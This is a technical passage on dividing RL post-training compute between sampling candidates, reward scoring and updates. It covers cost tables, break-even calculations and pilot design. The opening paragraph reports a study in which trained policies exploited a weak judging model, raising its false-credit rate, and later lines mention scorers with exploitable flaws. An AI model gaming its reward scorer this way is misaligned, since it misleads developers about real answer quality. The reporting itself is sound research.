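A larger budget also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit a learned scorer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with GRPO against a weak judging model on medical questions. The rate at which the judge wrongly gave credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training, with similar results for policies of up to 32 billion parameters. The harm to quality was small, with the final checkpoint scoring 0.45% to 1.81% below the peak reward from stronger judges. The study didn't vary N, but it shows that more updates can make a scorer less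 reliable without an obvious collapse.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyze sampling with an imperfect reward model. Their bound on the error from limited sampling is proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(nN)

where n is the number of prompts. If every candidate costs the same and nN is fixed, the bound is smallest at N = 1, because more prompts reduce both terms. If processing a prompt is expensive, the best N is the ratio of that cost to the cost of generating one answer, raised to the power 2/3. For a 30,000-token conversation history and 500-token answers, the FLOP ratio is 60 and the best N is about 15. Neither rule depends on the total budget. But the bound describes how accurately a sample estimates a policy's average reward, not how quickly training improves the policy, and GRPO can't compare candidates at N = 1.

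The part of the bound that covers reward model error is more useful for planning. It multiplies the model's typical error on its own training data by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data, and more sampling doesn't reduce it. If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 and the factor is 2, the reward model can contribute an error of up to 0.10. With 10,000 prompts and four candidates each, the bound on sampling error is only about 0.02 at 95% confidence, ignoring the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues don't derive a budget rule from this, but it suggests that as the budget grows, some of it should eventually go toward a better reward model, or toward preference data closer to the policy's current answers.

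### Later studies of the budget

Most other 2026 work on allocation is about how to divide a given number of candidates among prompts, not how N should change with the budget. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small pilot sample to find informative prompts and gives them the remaining candidates. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) spreads one budget across prompts and epochs, and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) chooses at each step which question to sample.

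*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, July 2026) does count the compute that a learned scorer uses. It compares GRPO runs at roughly equal FLOPs and records the share spent on updates. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the runs that reached the highest training reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates when simple rules scored the answers, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps.

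These percentages follow almost entirely from how compute was counted, so they don't show two different optimal splits. Every run used two candidates per prompt and trained on both. Wilhelm and Kao count an update at about 85% of its usual compute, because they train only a small set of added parameters. Sampling usually takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and training takes 6, or 5.1 after that reduction. Updates therefore make up 5.1/7.1, or 72%, of the compute in any run scored by rules. Adding the 7-billion-parameter scorer lowers their share to about 43%. The number of updates doesn't affect either figure, and the number of added parameters barely does.

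The study therefore didn't test substantially different splits for a given scorer. Its own check supports this, because in the experiments that varied model size, a constant that ignored the update share predicted reward better than any of the fitted curves. The best accuracy for each type of scorer ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, which is within the likely noise. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't mean that training with a learned scorer needs fewer updates. Testing whether it does would require varying N and the number of updates separately at several budgets, with the scorer's compute included, as Cheng and colleagues did for rewards that took almost no compute.

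## How can a team estimate its own split?

A team can make a rough estimate from the compute needed to sample one more candidate, the compute needed to train on a pair, and a guess at the value of a pair. The calculation here is an illustration, not a published rule. It extends the earlier comparison of more candidates with more prompts, so it covers DPO with one pair per prompt and assumes that the pairs' expected gaps can be summed. The best number of candidates per prompt, N, is then the one that gives the largest total expected gap per unit of compute.

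In the basic case, with a reward model the size of the policy and one epoch, five candidates take 36WL FLOPs and have an expected gap of 2.33 standard deviations, or 6.46 per 100WL FLOPs. The table gives the same figures for other values of N and for three variations: a scorer so small that scoring takes almost no compute, three epochs instead of one, and generation that costs five times as much per FLOP as training.

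| Candidates (N) | Expected gap | Basic case | Scoring almost free | Three epochs | Generation five times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per prompt (WL) | – | 4N + 16 | 2N + 16 | 4N + 40 | 12N + 16 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 4.70 | 5.64 | 2.35 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 6.04 | 7.69 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 6.43 | 8.58 | 3.68 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 6.46 | 8.95 | 3.88 | 3.06 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 6.34 | 9.05 | 3.96 | 2.88 |
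| 7 | 2.70 | 6.15 | 9.01 | 3.98 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 5.93 | 8.90 | 3.95 | 2.54 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 4.41 | 7.36 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Best N | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The curve is flat near its peak. In the basic case, using four or six candidates instead of five loses at most 2%, and using eight loses 8%. Using two loses 27%, and using sixteen loses 32%.

The compute split varies much more than the best N does. At the best N, generation takes 28% of the compute in the basic case, 43% when scoring takes almost no compute, 21% with three epochs of training, and 58% when generation is compute-intensive. Copying another team's percentages is therefore riskier than copying its N.

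All four results depend on a single ratio, the compute each prompt requires regardless of N divided by the compute each candidate requires.

| Fixed cost ÷ cost per candidate | Best N |
|---|---|
| below 1.6 | 3 |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | 4 |
| 3.7 to 6.2 | 5 |
| 6.2 to 8.9 | 6 |
| 8.9 to 11.9 | 7 |
| 11.9 to 15.2 | 8 |

If training on a pair takes 12 GPU-seconds and generating and scoring each candidate takes 2, the ratio is 6 and the best N is 5. Any once-per-prompt expense, such as buying the prompt, belongs in the fixed cost and raises the best N. Two candidates are never the best choice, because a third raises the expected gap by half and the total cost by less than half. The same thresholds work for RFT with a reward model, since the best candidate's distance above the mean is half the gap. Imitating one winner for one epoch takes 6WL, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and a best N of 3.

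### Where the assumptions fail

What a model learns from different prompts partly overlaps, so the value of pairs doesn't simply add up. If total value grows only as the square root of the number of prompts, doubling them adds 41%, and the best N rises from five in the basic case to nine. A pair's value may also grow more slowly than its gap. If it grows as the square root of the gap, and prompts do add up, the best N falls from five to three. If both square roots apply, their effects cancel and the best N is five again. Hou and colleagues saw benchmark scores flatten as training went on, which points to overlap between prompts. Xiao and colleagues got nearly equal results from rejected answers at the mean and two standard deviations below it, which fits a pair's value growing more slowly than its gap.

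DPO gives every preference pair equal weight (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so the gap matters only through which answers the rule selects. Extreme pairs also did harm when Xiao and colleagues tried SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model. With 400 candidates and the usual best-against-worst rule, its length-controlled win rate was 44.6%, compared with a published 53.7% for five candidates. Part of that drop may come from differences between the two teams' setups. On Arena-Hard the drop was much smaller, from 36.5% to 34.8%. All the peaks in the table lie well below the pool sizes at which this problem appeared, so the formula fails mainly at pool sizes already above its estimated optimum.

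*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) also provides evidence on overlap. They used RFT on multiple-choice logic questions, with eight samples per question and a fixed number of training examples. Their method, GapFT, trains only on questions that the model gets wrong in its single most likely answer but right in at least one sample. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they also tried keeping only those questions that the first sample had solved and replacing the rest with questions the model already answered correctly. The kept questions made up about a quarter of the training set but gave 61% to 81% of GapFT's gain over training only on questions the model already answered correctly.

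Training on failed questions that only the fifth to eighth samples solved made no measurable difference (−0.2 points on one test and +0.2 on the other). The model learned some new answers, but each of these questions replaced a solved one in the training set, and the model forgot about as much as it learned. This supports a small N when training slots are scarce. A larger training set that also kept the solved questions did better still.

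Scorer errors don't change the best N if scores have the same correlation r with true quality at every N, because each gap shrinks by the same factor. But r matters when a team chooses a scorer. A reward model four times the size of the policy raises the compute per prompt to (10N + 16)WL, and the best value falls from 6.46 to 3.68 per 100WL. The larger model would have to raise r by 76% to make up for this, which is impossible if r is already 0.6. If generation takes five times as much compute, the required rise is 35%, from 0.6 to 0.81. This reasoning applies only to random errors, not to flaws that the policy can exploit.

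### Training or sampling at answer time?

A team could also skip training and run best-of-5 on every user query. Sampling and scoring five answers takes 20WL, compared with 2WL for a single answer, so this adds 18WL per query. Training on 60,000 prompts with five candidates each takes 36WL per prompt, or 2.16 million WL in total. If training captured the whole gain from best-of-5, it would use less total compute after 120,000 queries.

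Training usually captures only part of the gain from best-of-5. If it captures half, the model improves by 0.58 standard deviations. Best-of-2 gives almost as much, 0.56, for only 6WL extra per query, so the trained model has to answer about 360,000 queries before it saves compute. Doubling the original break-even point would give 240,000, which is too low because it assumes that matching the trained model takes half the extra compute of best-of-5, and best-of-2 takes less than that. A popular chatbot could answer 360,000 queries within a day, but an internal tool with 500 queries a day would need two years.

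One half is a guess, but experiments by Liu and colleagues give it some support. Training raised the Llama model's single-answer accuracy on one test from 50.3% to 62.6%. Before training, at least one of eight samples was right on 76.8% of the questions, so training closed 46% of the gap between the original model's single-answer accuracy and that figure. It closed 59% of the gap for Llama on the other test, and 60% and 81% for a Mistral model. One answer from these trained models was about as accurate as two to four samples from the original models with a perfect checker.

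These fractions probably understate the real skill that training transferred, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate the eight-sample figure. The comparison also assumes that answer-time sampling has a perfect checker, which few deployed systems have.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified model that can be solved exactly. In this model, sampling extra candidates at answer time is a better use of compute than adding training data when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The break-even calculation has no term for difficulty, so it is least reliable for tasks on which the policy rarely succeeds.

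### What training does to later sampling

A team can train the policy and still sample several answers per query, but the extra sampling then usually adds less. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, GRPO raised the accuracy of a single random sample from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 98.0% before training and about 96% after, a difference within the noise for 100 problems. Sampling 64 times instead of once therefore added about 55 points before training and only about 19 to 27 after.

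Some of the single-sample gain came from better formatting rather than better counting. A control run that rewarded any complete answer in the right format, correct or not, raised single-sample accuracy to 60.3%. But when each model gave its most likely answer instead of a random one, the control scored 63.7%, below the untrained model's 67.3%. A team that measures only random samples could mistake better formatting for learning.

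Other studies disagree about whether training merely makes existing abilities more reliable:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. Applied directly to the pretrained model, it raised both.
- *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts. The trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts, but their lead narrowed as the number approached 256.
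- *Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows how the prompt format can create an apparent gain. When the format suppressed the starting model's reasoning, training seemed to expand what the model could solve. When both models could reason in their usual format, training raised single-attempt accuracy by 7.2 points, but the two were close with many attempts.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) divides a fixed budget between training examples and attempts at answer time, in a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. There, training makes the failure rate fall faster with each additional attempt, so the best plan is to put more of the budget into training until it no longer speeds up that decline. The language-model results above mostly show the opposite, perhaps because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few strategies, which doesn't happen in the linear model.

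Preference training can narrow a policy even more sharply. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, with the usual KL penalty, greatly overrepresent majority preferences. If a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the ideal trained policy multiplies that answer's odds by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1 and a 60% majority preferring one of two equally likely answers, training moves their probabilities to about 98% and 2%. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes loss of diversity as a side effect of preference optimization. If training halves the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, best-of-5 sampling adds half as much to the average score, and the next round's pairs have half the score gap for the same compute.

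### Shorter training answers can limit longer ones

Capping answer length reduces the compute used for generation. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) examined how a cap during training affects a model that later has more room to reason. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on mathematics, stopping each answer at about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and giving unfinished answers no reward. They then tested it on the AIME competition with a range of length limits.

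| Token limit in the test | Before training | Trained with 4,000-token cap | Trained with 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

Before training, the model never finished an AIME answer within 4,000 tokens. Much of the gain at that limit therefore came from learning to finish. At the 64,000-token limit, the untrained model wrote 27,300 tokens on average and the model trained with the smaller cap wrote 5,000. The same reversal appeared in all 18 runs across three model families. The pattern was similar when a problem counted as solved if any of three answers was right.

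The harm comes from training on unnaturally short reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Zavidnyi and colleagues used RFT on correct answers that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, accuracy at the largest limit rose by 4.3 points. When they cut longer answers off and forced a conclusion, accuracy fell by 38.4 points. A stronger KL penalty reduced the drop in accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 22.3 points to 8.6, but it also reduced the gain at 8,000 tokens from 41.3 points to 23.2.

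On other tasks, the cap can be worthwhile. In programming, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored only 1.0 point lower at the largest limit, and its answers shrank from 38,300 tokens to 8,300. A team should therefore choose the cap based on the token limit users' answers will have, and test the trained model at that limit.

### Running a pilot

A pilot can replace most of the assumptions with measurements. The team starts by drawing 64 candidates for each of 300 typical prompts and scoring them all. With an equal-sized reward model, this uses 76,800WL of compute, or 3.6% of the compute for the 60,000-prompt run.

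One large draw is enough to estimate the results for every smaller N. For reward-model scores, the team repeatedly picks N of the 64 at random and averages the gap between best and worst. This gives a gap curve for its own prompts, without assuming a normal distribution. For right-or-wrong tasks, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends the standard unbiased estimate. If c of n samples are right, the chance that k of them include at least one success is

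1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 correct answers among 64, the estimate for eight attempts is 42%. The guide also warns against switching between single-attempt and many-attempt results to make a model look better.

The pilot may show little to gain. When Qwen2.5-7B was first tested, only about 2% of all the logic questions were missed by its single answer but solved by at least one of eight samples, and Liu and colleagues then gained just 0.3 points from training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that a starting model's success over several attempts roughly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning.

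Next, a trusted judge that plays no part in training, preferably a group of people, should check the scorer. The judge should compare the scorer's top candidate with a random one from the same prompt, for pools of 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Comparing only the best and worst candidates can be misleading, because even a poor scorer may recognize an obviously bad answer. With a sound scorer, the top candidate should win more often as the pool grows. If it starts to win less often, the scorer is overrating some answers, and the team should keep N below that point. With 300 comparisons per pool size, a 75% win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

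The team can then train small models at three widely spaced values of N, with the same total cost for each.

| Candidates (N) | Prompts | Cost per prompt | Total cost | Predicted value, relative to N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 24WL | 36,000WL | 73% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 36WL | 36,000WL | 100% |
| 16 | 450 | 80WL | 36,000WL | 68% |

Testing four candidates against six would be pointless, since the formula predicts almost the same gain for both. Even the runs in the table may be hard to tell apart. If five candidates raise the win rate by 10 points, the formula predicts gains of about 7 points for the other two settings, a difference of only about 3 points. A test with 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points for each model. Each setting also needs a suitable learning rate, because the runs with more candidates make fewer updates.

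Chaudhry's approach to noise is a good one to follow. Before training, he committed to counting a difference only if it was more than twice the variation between random seeds and had the same sign on a harder test set. However, the RFT seeds shared one set of candidates, so their spread left out the variation from sampling. Sampling new candidates for each seed would include it. A single run can be misleading even with a fixed seed. When Liu and colleagues repeated a run with identical data and settings, average accuracy on one test moved by only 0.07 points, but the result changed on 331 of 1,367 questions.

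Nine runs, three for each N, would use 324,000WL of compute, or 15% of the main run. That is hard to justify if the team is choosing between four candidates and eight, where the formula predicts a difference of less than 10%. The runs make more sense before a main run several times larger, or when the pilot's gap curve looks very different from the normal one.

The team should record KL divergence and answer length alongside quality for every run. Hou and colleagues found that GRPO and PPO reached similar benchmark scores, but GRPO moved much further from the starting model and its answers grew considerably longer. Longer answers also take more compute whenever the model is used after training. If answers grow by 20%, a million queries take an extra 400,000WL of compute, nearly a fifth of what the main training run uses.

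The pilot's best N may not be the best for the full run. The square-root calculation suggests moving from five candidates toward nine as prompts become redundant, but a scorer with exploitable flaws is a reason to keep N low. Repeating the two best settings at four times the pilot budget would show whether the gap between them is widening or closing. In iterative DPO, the team can also use each round as a new pilot by remeasuring the spread of scores and the judge's agreement on a few hundred prompts before generating the rest.
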